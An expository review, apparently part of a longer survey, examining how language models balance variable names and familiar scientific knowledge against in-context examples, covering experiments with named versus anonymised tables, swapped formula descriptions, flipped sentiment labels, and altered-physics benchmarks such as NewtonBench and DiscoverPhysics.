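PhysGym hides the variable names last, after every other description, and it never gives a model names without data. Ma and colleagues studied names by themselves, with zero to 100 examples, on 20 tables of real measurements from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry, dental anatomy and city transport. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each example was a row with its answer, and the model had to predict one number for a new row, such as the diameter of a tooth or a day's trips from a bike-share station.

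### The same numbers with and without names

For each table, Ma and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that contained the same example rows in the same order and asked about the same new row. Only one prompt in each pair gave the column names. The difficulty of the data and the random choice of examples affect both prompts equally, so the difference between their scores measures what the names contribute. The team repeated the comparison with five random draws of examples. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the output, and answered without written reasoning.

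The score is again R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The table shows medians across the 20 datasets.

| Examples | R² without names | R² with names | Gain from names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.4 | −0.335 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.236 |
| 25 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.040 |

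The gain from names shrinks as examples accumulate, partly because R² cannot exceed 1 and leaves little room for improvement at the bottom of the table. If we interpolate between the rows, five examples with names match about 12 without, ten match about 23, 25 match about 48, and 50 match more than 100. Adding names therefore had roughly the same effect as doubling the data at every size. A prior equivalent to a fixed number of extra examples would not produce this pattern. One possible explanation is that names let the model use prior information about which inputs matter, and in which direction, so it has fewer unknowns to estimate.

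The score of −0.335 for names alone could mean that the predictions were in the right order but on the wrong scale. Ma and colleagues therefore also computed the squared correlation between predictions and true values, which ignores scale, and it was only 0.107. The models apparently needed a few examples before they could use background information about the variables to make good predictions.

Names also account for the models' advantage over conventional statistical learning. With five examples, the three best conventional methods had a median R² of −0.081, far below the language models with names and close to the language models without them. With 100 examples, the conventional methods reached 0.846, almost level with the language models' 0.865. CARTE, another conventional method, takes column names as input but gained at most 0.025 from them, because names help most when a program has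 a lot of knowledge to connect them to.

A model might also remember the table itself. Comparing named and unnamed prompts can't rule this out, as *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) acknowledges about its own test with masked names, because a name could trigger recall of a memorised table. Ma and colleagues therefore included six datasets released after the training cutoffs of all five models. Three contain new laboratory measurements. The other three are weaker evidence because they contain June 2026 records from bike-share and bus services that have published similar data for years. Feature names (the names of the input columns) raised the median R² on all six, by 0.01 to 0.37. Another eleven datasets had never been public, although some of their rows may come from published experiments. Memory of whole tables is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

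The paired prompts also differed somewhat in wording, and only the named version included units. To check whether this mattered, Ma and colleagues built a stricter format in which both prompts used codes such as x1, gave the same units and target name, and differed only in the lines defining each code. Feature names still raised the median R² by 0.305, compared with 0.334 in the original format.

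That figure overstates the gain on a typical dataset because it is the gap between two medians, which can come from different datasets. The median gain within a dataset was 0.089 in the stricter format. The gain was above 0.1 on half of the datasets and below 0.07 on the other half, so names made a large difference in some tasks and almost none in others. In the original format, the smallest gain was on a drug-solubility dataset whose column names are molecular descriptors that convey little meaning.

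### Rescaled, shuffled and borrowed names

A name such as "tooth height" could help by indicating how large the values should be, what role the column plays, or merely what field the data come from. Ma and colleagues separated these contributions by breaking the match between names and values in different ways, always with five examples.

| Condition | Gain in median R² over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
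| Correct names, rescaled values | 0.234 |
| Shuffled names | 0.046 |
| Names from another field | −0.063 |

To rescale the values, they multiplied or divided each column by its own undisclosed factor between 5 and about 32, and did the same in the matching prompts without names. A tooth 8 millimetres wide might appear as 80. The model can no longer use its knowledge of how big teeth are, but it still knows that molars are wider than incisors and can use that. About two thirds of the gain remained.

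Shuffling kept the values and the list of names but attached every feature name to the wrong column. The gain nearly vanished, so most of the benefit depends on knowing which column is which. The remaining gain probably came from the target name, which was still correct, since shuffled names were only 0.010 better than the target name alone in paired comparisons. Replacing all the names, including the target name, with names from an unrelated field gave a paired estimate of −0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero and so isn't evidence of harm.

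Wrong names did surprisingly little harm. If the models relied on names enough to gain 0.343 from correct ones, shuffled names should have pushed many predictions in the wrong direction. The models may have detected that the values didn't fit the names and ignored the names. Or the wrong names may have hurt performance on some datasets while knowledge of the field helped on others. The averages don't distinguish these explanations.

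Earlier and smaller models show much the same pattern. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) replaced feature names with unrelated ones that suited the same range of values, such as "Married" for "Smoker Status". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about as well as they did with neutral labels. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model choose which columns a separate predictor should use. In regression tasks, R² was 0.196 higher when Qwen was given real names than when it was given anonymised ones, and 0.161 higher than when it was given shuffled ones, so shuffled names again did slightly better than anonymised ones. In classification tasks, the differences were less than a tenth as large, though measured on a different scale.

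Shuffling and anonymising variable names measure different things, however, and the results do not always agree. In *Beyond Correctness*, Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the difference in performance between correct and altered names *content sensitivity*, and the difference between correct names and a suitable neutral version *predictive utility*. They reanalysed TabLLM, a 2023 system that feeds rows of a table to a language model as text, using AUROC, the chance that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a credit dataset, correct names beat permuted names by 0.066 but did 0.003 worse than neutral labels. The system was therefore sensitive to the names but gained nothing from the correct ones; the permuted names had simply lowered its score. On a banking dataset, correct names beat neutral labels by 0.089, but permuted names scored even higher than correct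 ones.

An evaluator who ran only the shuffled condition would have drawn the wrong conclusion on both datasets. This mistake seems common. Sheem and colleagues examined 18 published claims that names or similar information improve prediction, and found only one with a control that clearly isolated the benefit. In the data from Ma and colleagues, the two measures are close, at 0.297 and 0.343, because shuffled names did little harm.

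The models were already using the variable names without being instructed to. Adding instructions to treat the names as informative, or to consider causal relations between the variables, changed R² by less than 0.002 in paired comparisons.

### Swapping width and depth

In real tables, correct variable names and examples point to the same relation, so it's hard to know which a model used. Ma and colleagues therefore built 25 tasks from textbook formulas. In each task, the examples leave one question open that can be answered only from the names.

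One task asks how far a beam bends under a load at its middle. With the load, length and material fixed, the deflection is

y = C / (width × depth³)

where C is a constant that the prompt does not give. Depth matters much more than width, which is why a plank standing on its edge bends less than the same plank lying flat. In all five examples, width and depth are equal. If both are s, the formula gives C/s⁴, and exchanging width and depth also gives C/s⁴. The examples reveal C and how deflection changes with overall size, but they contain no information about which dimension matters more.

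The model then predicts the deflection for unequal dimensions, such as x1 = 100 and x2 = 200 millimetres. One version of the prompt describes x1 as the width and x2 as the depth. Another swaps the two descriptions, and a third calls them "first geometric dimension" and "second geometric dimension". All the numbers stay the same, so if the prediction reverses when the descriptions do, the names caused the reversal. In half of the runs, the columns are in the opposite order, which cancels any general preference for the first column.

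Ma and colleagues summarise the predictions with a *relation score*. Write ŷ(u, v) for the model's prediction when x1 = u and x2 = v, and f(u, v) for the answer when x1 is the width and x2 the depth. Then

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

A beam 100 millimetres wide and 200 deep should bend a quarter as much as one 200 wide and 100 deep. A model that predicts bends of 2 and 8 millimetres, respectively, scores log(1/4)/log(1/4) = 1. Predictions of 8 and 2 score −1, and equal predictions score 0. The score depends only on the ratio, so predictions of 20 and 80 would also score 1.

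On the beam task, the median score was 0.95 with the usual descriptions, −0.82 with the descriptions swapped and 0.00 with neutral ones. The swap changed the sign of the median in all 25 tasks. Across 2,500 individual comparisons, swapping the names moved the score in the expected direction in 92% and reversed its sign in 69%. Of the predicted values, 79% were closer to the answer implied by the assigned names than to the answer implied by the opposite names.

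This is strong evidence that variable names can determine a prediction when the data are inconclusive. It does not show whether the models would follow conclusive data that contradicted the names.

### Contradicting examples and the prior weight

Ma and colleagues took 12 of the tasks and replaced some of the five examples with new ones in which the two inputs differed and the answer followed the swapped relation. In the beam task, deflection in these examples depends mostly on the dimension that the prompt calls width. They also ran the same examples with neutral descriptions to see what the models would predict from the data alone.

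| Contradicting examples out of five | Score with names | Score with neutral labels | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.36 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.70 | −0.93 | 0.12 |

These are medians for the beam task, and the last column applies the formula that Ma and colleagues give for the *prior weight*:

prior weight = (T with names − T with neutral labels) / (1 − T with neutral labels)

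The denominator is the distance from the score with the examples alone to 1, the score that the names alone would give. The numerator is how far adding the names moves the score along that distance. With one contradicting example, the score is −0.20 without the names and 0.47 with them, so the weight is (0.47 + 0.20) / (1 + 0.20) = 0.56. A weight of 1 means that the examples have no effect on the prediction, and a weight of 0 means that the names have no effect.

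Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, the weight was 0.29 for the beam task and 0.43 for all tasks and models together. Five contradicting examples with names moved the predictions about as far as 2.4 examples did without names. The weight differed greatly between tasks. It was 0.17 for a task about bending and twisting a shaft and 1.00 for one about the strength of soil, where the median score stayed at 1 even when all five examples contradicted the names. With neutral labels, the same soil examples brought the score to −0.97, so the models could learn the swapped relation from the data when the names were removed.

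The five models also differed a lot. The two fitted columns come from the Bayesian updating model introduced earlier, in which each contradicting example divides the odds in favour of the named relation by a fixed factor.

| Model | Score with names, no contradiction | Prior weight | Fitted prior | Fitted factor per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
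| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

A low prior weight shows that variable names had little influence on a model's predictions, but not that the data had any. Ma and colleagues describe the weight as the share of a prediction that comes from the prior and not from the examples. However, a model that ignored both names and examples, and always treated the two inputs alike, would have a weight of exactly 0. The neutral condition is therefore needed to tell whether the data had an influence. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a prior weight of 0.04, which suggests that it relied almost entirely on the data, yet it responded to the data least. With neutral labels and four contradicting examples, its score was only −0.30, compared with −0.84 for GPT-5.2 and −0.86 for Gemini 3 Flash.

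A high weight is ambiguous too, because it depends on how strongly a model responds to each example as well as on its prior. For example, two ideal observers might both start at odds of 9 to 1 for the relation implied by the names. If each contradicting example halves the odds, the prior weight after five examples is 0.20. If each example divides them by 1.35, the weight is 0.59. The second observer then appears to rely on the names three times as much, even though both started with the same prior.

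### The fitted Bayesian observer

The fitted observer separates these two influences. It applies the earlier straight line for the log-odds, a − kb, with the named relation and the swapped relation as the only hypotheses. After k contradicting examples, the probability of the named relation is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − kb))

The predicted relation score is 2P − 1, so certainty in the named relation gives 1, certainty in the swapped relation gives −1, and equal probabilities give 0. The starting point a is 0 when the labels are neutral. Ma and colleagues fitted a and the slope b to each model and task. They required b to be the same with and without names, so the names could change only the starting point in the fitted observer.

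In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues tested the observer on data it had not been fitted to. Each prompt contained 20 examples, and between 0 and 20 of them contradicted the names. They fitted the observer to the prompts with at most five contradicting examples and used it to predict the results for prompts with 8, 12, 16 and 20. The correlation between predicted and observed prior weights was between 0.87 and 0.997 for four models, but −0.80 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

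A correlation across four points is a lenient test. The prior weight of any model that responds to data will fall as contradicting examples accumulate, and nearly any falling curve would correlate well with that decline. The errors on individual tasks are more informative. On the scale from −1 to 1, the root-mean-square error in the predicted score was 0.26 for GPT-5.2, 0.40 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.51 for Qwen3.5-397B, 0.52 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5.

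DeepSeek-V3.2's errors mostly went in the same direction. With names, its scores were on average 0.40 lower than predicted, meaning that it moved towards the contradicting examples faster than the observer did. The other four models' errors roughly cancelled across tasks, so the observer describes their average behaviour well but predicts individual tasks much less reliably. For those four models, five of the 48 combinations of model and task had an average error above 0.5. In three of the five, the model had followed the names closely up to the fifth contradicting example, so the data used for fitting could not distinguish a very strong prior from ignoring the examples completely.

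Ma and colleagues also ran a goodness-of-fit test, which did not reject the observer for any of the five models. This adds little evidence, because the observer also passed the test for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose later behaviour it predicted wrongly. The alternatives they considered were variants of the same observer, such as one that let names change b. Comparing the observer with non-Bayesian rules would be a harder test. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to this by fitting language models' estimates with a simple linear rule, an observer with a fixed prior and an observer that updates from trial to trial. It also does not treat a good fit in unchanging conditions as sufficient evidence of Bayesian behaviour.

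The conversion from probability to score is also ambiguous. Suppose a model predicts deflections of 3 and 6 millimetres where the right ratio is 1 to 4. Its relation score is 0.5, which the observer interprets as 75% confidence in the correct formula. But a model that assigned high probability to a wrong formula, in which deflection depends on width to the power −1.5 and depth to the power −2.5, would make the same predictions. A model that has learned only roughly that depth matters more than width can therefore get the same score as one that divides its probability between two exact laws. Some of the variation in fitted priors may come from differences in how accurately the models have learned the formulas.

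The fitted rates also suggest that the models update much too slowly. The examples in these tasks contain no noise, and the two relations give answers that differ by at least 25% on every contradicting example. An observer who knew the formula and its constants, and allowed for typical errors of 10%, would change the odds by a factor of at least 12 per example, but the fitted factors are between 1.07 and 1.58. If the models are Bayesian, they treat exact data as extremely noisy. More plausibly, they can't evaluate the formula precisely when they have to answer at once. Ma and colleagues' phrase "consistent with Bayesian updating" is fair for the shape of the curves, but the models learn much less from each example than it supports.

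### Examples that agree with a known formula

Bayes' rule also implies that examples that agree with the prior should strengthen it. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, using 60 tasks based on university textbook formulas. The model had to infer hidden quantities, such as an object's cooling rate, from the data and use them to calculate an answer. GPT-5.2 attempted each task both with no examples and with ten examples generated by the formula it needed.

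In economics, the model's accuracy fell from 88% without examples to 76% with one and 73% with ten. Accuracy also fell in chemistry, barely changed in physics and biology, and rose from 55% to 69% in geoscience. According to a classifier that read the model's written reasoning, the share of answers derived from the known formula fell in all five fields, by 6 to 20 percentage points. In one economics task, the model worked out the market equilibrium correctly but then got the final quantity wrong by interpolating between two examples.

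Ma and colleagues think this fits their Bayesian account, since a prior matters less as examples accumulate. That doesn't explain the loss of accuracy in economics. An observer who already favours the right formula should become more confident in it after seeing data that fit, and keep using it. The large drop after one example also looks unlike gradual updating. Jang and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that examples lead the model to switch from deriving the answer to fitting a pattern. The experiments by Ma and colleagues could not have revealed such a switch directly, because the models returned only a number.

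The rise in geoscience is easier to reconcile with learning from data. Jang and colleagues call it an apparent improvement because the model often reached the right number without a correct derivation. But in the case they describe, the model without examples used the right law and shifted a distance in the wrong direction, and the examples showed the correct convention. Learning a convention from examples is a legitimate use of data, even if it isn't scientific reasoning.

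They also replaced each field's vocabulary with invented terms while keeping the mathematics the same. Without examples, accuracy in economics fell from 88% to 2.5%. Ten examples raised it to 40%, whereas they had lowered it with the original vocabulary. This is an extreme version of Agent A, which can learn something from data but recalls so much from the names that data add little. The real tables in the study by Ma and colleagues are different because no textbook formula gives the answer, and names without data were nearly useless there.

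### When a strong prior helps

A high prior weight helps when the names are right and the data don't determine the answer, as the earlier comparison of Gemini 3 Flash with DeepSeek-V3.2 showed. Across the 25 tasks with five uninformative examples, the five models ranked in the same order by accuracy as by prior weight. A scientist with few measurements from a narrow range would do better with Gemini 3 Flash.

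Relying on the names does harm when the data are right and the names are misleading, for example because someone mislabelled two columns or a new material behaves unlike the familiar ones. With all five examples contradicting the names, Gemini 3 Flash still scored 0.13, slightly on the side of the names. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing a model with a smaller prior weight when one expects departures from established knowledge. But the model also needs to respond strongly to each observation, and a low prior weight doesn't guarantee that. In their results, with four of the five examples contradicting the names, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.10 and GPT-5.2 scored −0.08, although GPT-5.2 had started with a much stronger prior.

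This evidence is all behavioural, and the curves would look the same whether a model represented two hypotheses and weighed them or blended a remembered tendency with a numerical pattern. The formulas also have only two inputs and two possible arrangements, so the results don't directly show how models would handle problems in which the names suggest a whole family of laws and the data favour something outside it. Ma and colleagues switched off written reasoning for the swapped and contradicted tasks. On the real tables, allowing about 2,000 tokens for reasoning brought no consistent improvement. In the beam task, however, a model that could reason at length might calculate both versions of the formula, compare them with a single contradicting example and change its answer at once. Its prior weight could then be much lower than the one measured here, even if its knowledge were the same.

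## Tasks in which familiar knowledge gives the wrong answer

Hiding names or descriptions shows how much a model's score drops without them, but the drop can have several causes, as the PhysGym results illustrate. A test gives a clearer result when recall and the data lead to different answers, because the model's answer shows which one it followed. The beam tasks with swapped descriptions and contradicting examples used this kind of conflict, and so do evidence flips, in which an evaluator edits data files until they support a different answer. Most research on conflict uses simpler material, mainly the labels in sentiment classification and, more recently, altered laws of physics.

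### Random, flipped and unrelated labels

In sentiment classification, a model labels a review positive or negative. Suppose an evaluator gives the model a prompt with four labelled reviews and asks it to label a fifth, "I loved every minute". The evaluator can change the labels and keep the reviews the same.

| Review | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
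| "A joy from start to finish" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| "Dull and far too long" | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| "The cast is superb" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "I wanted my money back" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| Fifth review, by recall | positive | positive | positive | no answer |
| Fifth review, by learning | positive | no answer | negative | foo |

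Suppose two agents label many such reviews, half of them positive. Both understand the reviews, but the first uses only the ordinary meaning of the labels, while the second learns their meaning only from the examples. Each guesses when it has no answer. They score as follows if the evaluator grades them by the true sentiment and counts "foo" as positive.

| Labels in the examples | Agent that only recalls | Agent that only learns |
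|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 100% | 50% |
| Flipped | 100% | 0% |
| Unrelated | 50% | 100% |

Random labels separate the two agents, but most real models can both learn from examples and use what they already know. A model that looks for a pattern, finds none and falls back on the ordinary meaning of "positive" will score 100%, just like one that never looked. A high score with random labels therefore doesn't show that a model can't learn from examples. Unrelated labels show whether a model can learn a mapping when it has nothing to recall, but only flipped labels make it choose between the mapping in the examples and its own knowledge.

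Even flipped labels require very little learning. The model can already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so it only has to learn from the examples which label goes with which sentiment. An observer who was certain that the labels followed a consistent rule would need just one example.

### Model size and symbol tuning

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave older models from OpenAI and Google 16 examples per label and flipped a growing share of the labels. They graded the answers by the true labels, so a model that followed the examples without error would score 0% once every label was flipped. The scores of small models stayed fairly flat, but the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. If it had always followed the flipped labels,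 with its usual rate of errors, it would have scored 9.7%. Its actual score is consistent with following the examples about 84% of the time and the ordinary meaning of the labels otherwise.

Wei and colleagues conclude that this ability emerges with scale. The best evidence comes from Google's PaLM, whose three versions differ only in size. GPT-3 fits the conclusion less well, because its largest version has about 175 billion parameters and its accuracy still never fell clearly below guessing. Wei and colleagues count it as a small model because it behaved like one, which makes that part of the conclusion circular.

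They also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM given further training on tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning). With unrelated labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Instruction tuning apparently made the models better at learning what a label means from examples, but also more reliant on its usual meaning. Testing with unrelated labels alone would have shown only the first effect.

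A second paper with Jerry Wei as first author, *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023), proposed a remedy. Wei and colleagues trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and letter combinations. They left out the instructions, so the models could learn the task only from the examples. This training included no flipped labels, but it raised scores on flipped labels by 26.5 to 34.0 points, depending on model size. These tests also flipped the correct answers, so a perfect learner would score 100%, not 0% as in the earlier paper.

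Symbol tuning brought the models back to about the level of PaLM without instruction tuning, or slightly above it, but the average was still not significantly better than guessing. An average near 50% can come from a model that guesses on every dataset, or from one that follows the examples on some datasets and its prior on others. The second is more likely, because the symbol-tuned models did much better than guessing on a few datasets. Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's score by 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary labels.

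### Small models and the "semantic override rate"

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, returned to the question with eight newer open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, and concludes that a few examples cannot make such models adopt flipped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task. The paper defines this as the share of predictions that meet two conditions at once:

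prediction = true label, and prediction = label that the flipped examples call for

For a positive review, the first condition requires "positive" and the second requires "negative", so no prediction can meet both. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because the flip moves every label to a different one. A model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would have an override rate of zero, and so would one that answered at random. The rate is therefore zero by definition and gives no information about the models. The abstract describes the rate as correctness under the flipped meanings, which would be a sensible measure, but the formula doesn't compute that.

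The paper's other results allow a proper check because, with only two labels, every answer that differs from the true label matches the flipped one. The share of answers that follow the examples is therefore 100% minus the accuracy. The table shows results for five of the models on SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, with eight examples.

| Model | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | Answers that follow the flipped labels |
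|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 91.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

With eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama followed the flipped labels more often than not. Its accuracy was 78.5%, 83.4%, 66.4% and 37.4% with one, two, four and eight examples, so it was still falling steeply when the experiment stopped. Wei and colleagues had used 32 examples in their tests of model size. Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, hardly responded to the flipped labels. These figures support the conclusion that small models differ a lot in how much eight examples can change their answers, which is much weaker than the paper's conclusion.

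The wording of the prompt may also have made the models less likely to follow the flipped labels. The instruction was to classify the sentiment of the review, even when the labels were flipped, so a model that gave the true sentiment was following the instruction. The instruction-tuned Llama followed the flipped labels less than the base version did on four of the five two-label tasks, which fits the earlier results for Flan-PaLM.

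Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion with models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 32 examples. They graded answers by the flipped labels and found that every model did better with flipped examples than with none. This standard is easier to meet, because a model that has seen no examples gives the ordinary labels. It therefore presumably starts well below chance, and its score rises as soon as the examples make it less likely to give those labels. The two sets of results are compatible, since in both, flipped examples move small models towards the new mapping, and neither shows a size below which the examples have no effect.

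### Task recognition and task learning

Examples can also raise a model's score without teaching it which label goes with which review. They show that the answer should be "positive" or "negative" and not "good" or a whole sentence. Researchers call this *task recognition*, and learning the relation between inputs and labels *task learning*.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads involved in each process in language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head scored high for task recognition if its output pushed the model towards the set of labels as a whole, and high for task learning if it pushed the model towards the correct label over the others. When the researchers disabled the 3% of heads with the highest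 recognition scores, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% for task learning reduced that share by only about 10%, but reduced accuracy by about 30%.

Changing the prompts separated the two kinds of heads in a similar way. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example reviews, which left no relation to learn, disabling the learning heads made little difference. When they replaced the labels with "0" and "1", disabling the recognition heads had much less effect than before, while disabling the learning heads had about the usual effect.

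This is good evidence for two separable processes, but "task learning" may be too strong a name for the second. With ordinary labels, the correct answer is also the recalled one, so a head that pushes towards it could be using recall or learning. The learning heads attend mostly to the new review and much less to the labels of the examples, as heads that judge sentiment would. They may still be needed when the labels are "0" and "1" because they supply the sentiment, which another part of the model then links to a symbol. Flipped labels could help to settle this, because for a positive review, a head that has learned the new mapping should push towards "negative", while one that relies on recall should still push towards "positive".

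The distinction also affects how to interpret a no-data baseline. When Yang and colleagues took the output of the recognition heads from prompts with examples and added it to prompts without examples, accuracy rose to about the level that examples normally produce. In classification, then, much of the gain from data can come from showing the model which answers are allowed. Evaluators can reduce this effect by listing the allowed answers in every condition, including the baseline.

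### Altered laws in NewtonBench

A model has to learn more when a law of physics is altered than when labels are flipped, because a law can be altered in many ways. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) changed the operators and exponents in 12 well-known laws. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ is F = G·m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. One series of alterations to this law runs as follows.

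| Difficulty | Altered law |
|---|---|
| Easy | F = G′·m₁m₂ / r^1.5 |
| Medium | F = G′·(m₁m₂)² / r^1.5 |
| Hard | F = G′·(m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 |

The constant G′ has new units, so the equation remains dimensionally consistent. Each of the 12 laws has three such series, which makes 108 altered laws. Zheng and colleagues place each altered law in three settings, which gives 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, an experiment returns the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system whose other equations are given to the model. To find an altered law for the speed of sound, for example, the model may have to work backwards from the time an echo takes to return. The model can run up to 10 rounds of 20 experiments. Its answer counts as correct if it has the right form, whatever the value of the constant.

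Input names such as "m1" and "dist" suggest the real law, but that law is always wrong, so an agent that only recalled it would score zero. Some changes are easy to detect. A single comparison refutes Newton's law when doubling the distance divides the force by about 2.8 instead of 4. The change from a product to a sum is easier to miss. If a model always uses two equal masses m, then (m₁ + m₂)² is 4m² and m₁m₂ is m², so the constant can absorb the difference and the familiar product fits every measurement. A model that reports the product has accounted for all its evidence but has failed to test unequal masses, which would have exposed the difference.

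The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by three of the 11 models, without a tool for running code.

| Model | Easy law, measured directly | Hard law, measured directly | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

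GPT-5 solved nearly nine in ten of the hard laws when it could measure them directly, so it can set a familiar law aside. Its score fell to 40.3% when the same laws were part of complex systems, most likely because it had to work back through the other equations, although it may also have relied more on familiar laws because the evidence was harder to interpret. Many of GPT-4.1's failures were probably arithmetic errors. When it could run code, its overall score rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, and its score on easy laws measured directly rose from 16.7% to 52.1%.

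A low score in NewtonBench is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on the familiar law over the data. When a task has only two labels and they are flipped, every wrong answer is the recalled one, but a wrong equation may be neither the altered law nor the familiar one. The main results give accuracy and prediction error, but a count of how often each model submitted the textbook law would be more informative. They also lack a control with unaltered laws. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes such a control, a simulated room with ordinary physics, alongside 14 scenes that each change one law.

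These scores are also old. GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, and newer models probably do much better. In the NewtonBench runs by Yuh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always picked the true law from a list, though that is easier than finding the law unaided.

### Unfamiliar worlds in DiscoverPhysics

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench tells the model which variables matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) leaves much more for the model to find. It has 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions, forces that fade unusually fast with distance and forces that periodically reverse. The model chooses the positions, speeds and charges of test particles, releases them and receives noisy records of their motion. After up to 16 rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. It passes if the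 program's normalised error is below 10% and another language model, using a rubric written by people, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

In the results from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% when one success in five attempts was enough. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, and the best open model, Qwen3.5-397B, passed 4.5% and 9.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran at their default reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning. Scores from later papers are not always comparable. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), for example, uses three of the worlds, ten rounds and more noise.

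A pass is strong evidence that the model used its data, because the prompt does not reveal the force law or the hidden particles. But the data may have led the model to a law it already knew, as in Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning, since forces that fade exponentially with distance appear in physics textbooks.

The causes of failure are less clear. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of any model but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust its parameters instead of rethinking it. This resembles a strong prior, but the law the model settles on need not be the familiar one. They attribute the strongest models' failures mainly to too little experimentation. One model missed a force that changed over time because it had not measured at enough moments. The data it had collected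 gave it little reason to abandon its explanation, so this failure does not show that it favored recalled knowledge over data.

### When distrust of the data is reasonable

A model that keeps to familiar knowledge may be reasoning well. If five measurements appear to refute the law of gravitation, a faulty instrument is a much better explanation than new physics. Similar reasoning applies to the labels in a prompt. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has reversed all the labels, and a 1 in 100 chance that someone has assigned them at random. If the labels are reversed, every example will be flipped; if they are random, each example has a one in two chance of being flipped. After three flipped examples, the odds still favour random labels over reversed ones by 5 to 4, and the observer should go by the ordinary meaning of the words. After eight, the odds favour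 reversal by about 26 to 1. A model that distrusts the labels could therefore be justified in ignoring three consistently flipped examples, but hardly 32.

Examples alone can't establish what the user wants, however many there are. Someone who asks for the sentiment of a review and supplies examples with reversed labels may want the reversed label or the true one. For a task that conflicts with familiar knowledge to be a fair test, the prompt must state that the task's labels or laws may differ from the usual ones, that the data are accurate apart from a stated amount of noise, and that the correct answer is the one that holds within the task. The DiscoverPhysics prompt meets much of this requirement. It describes a simulated universe, states that its laws "may differ from those in our own", and asks for the law that holds there.

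Such a warning also changes what the test measures, because it weakens the model's prior. A model that succeeds can learn an unfamiliar law when warned of one, but it might not detect an anomaly in a laboratory without a warning. Running the same tasks with and without the warning would show how much it affects the results.

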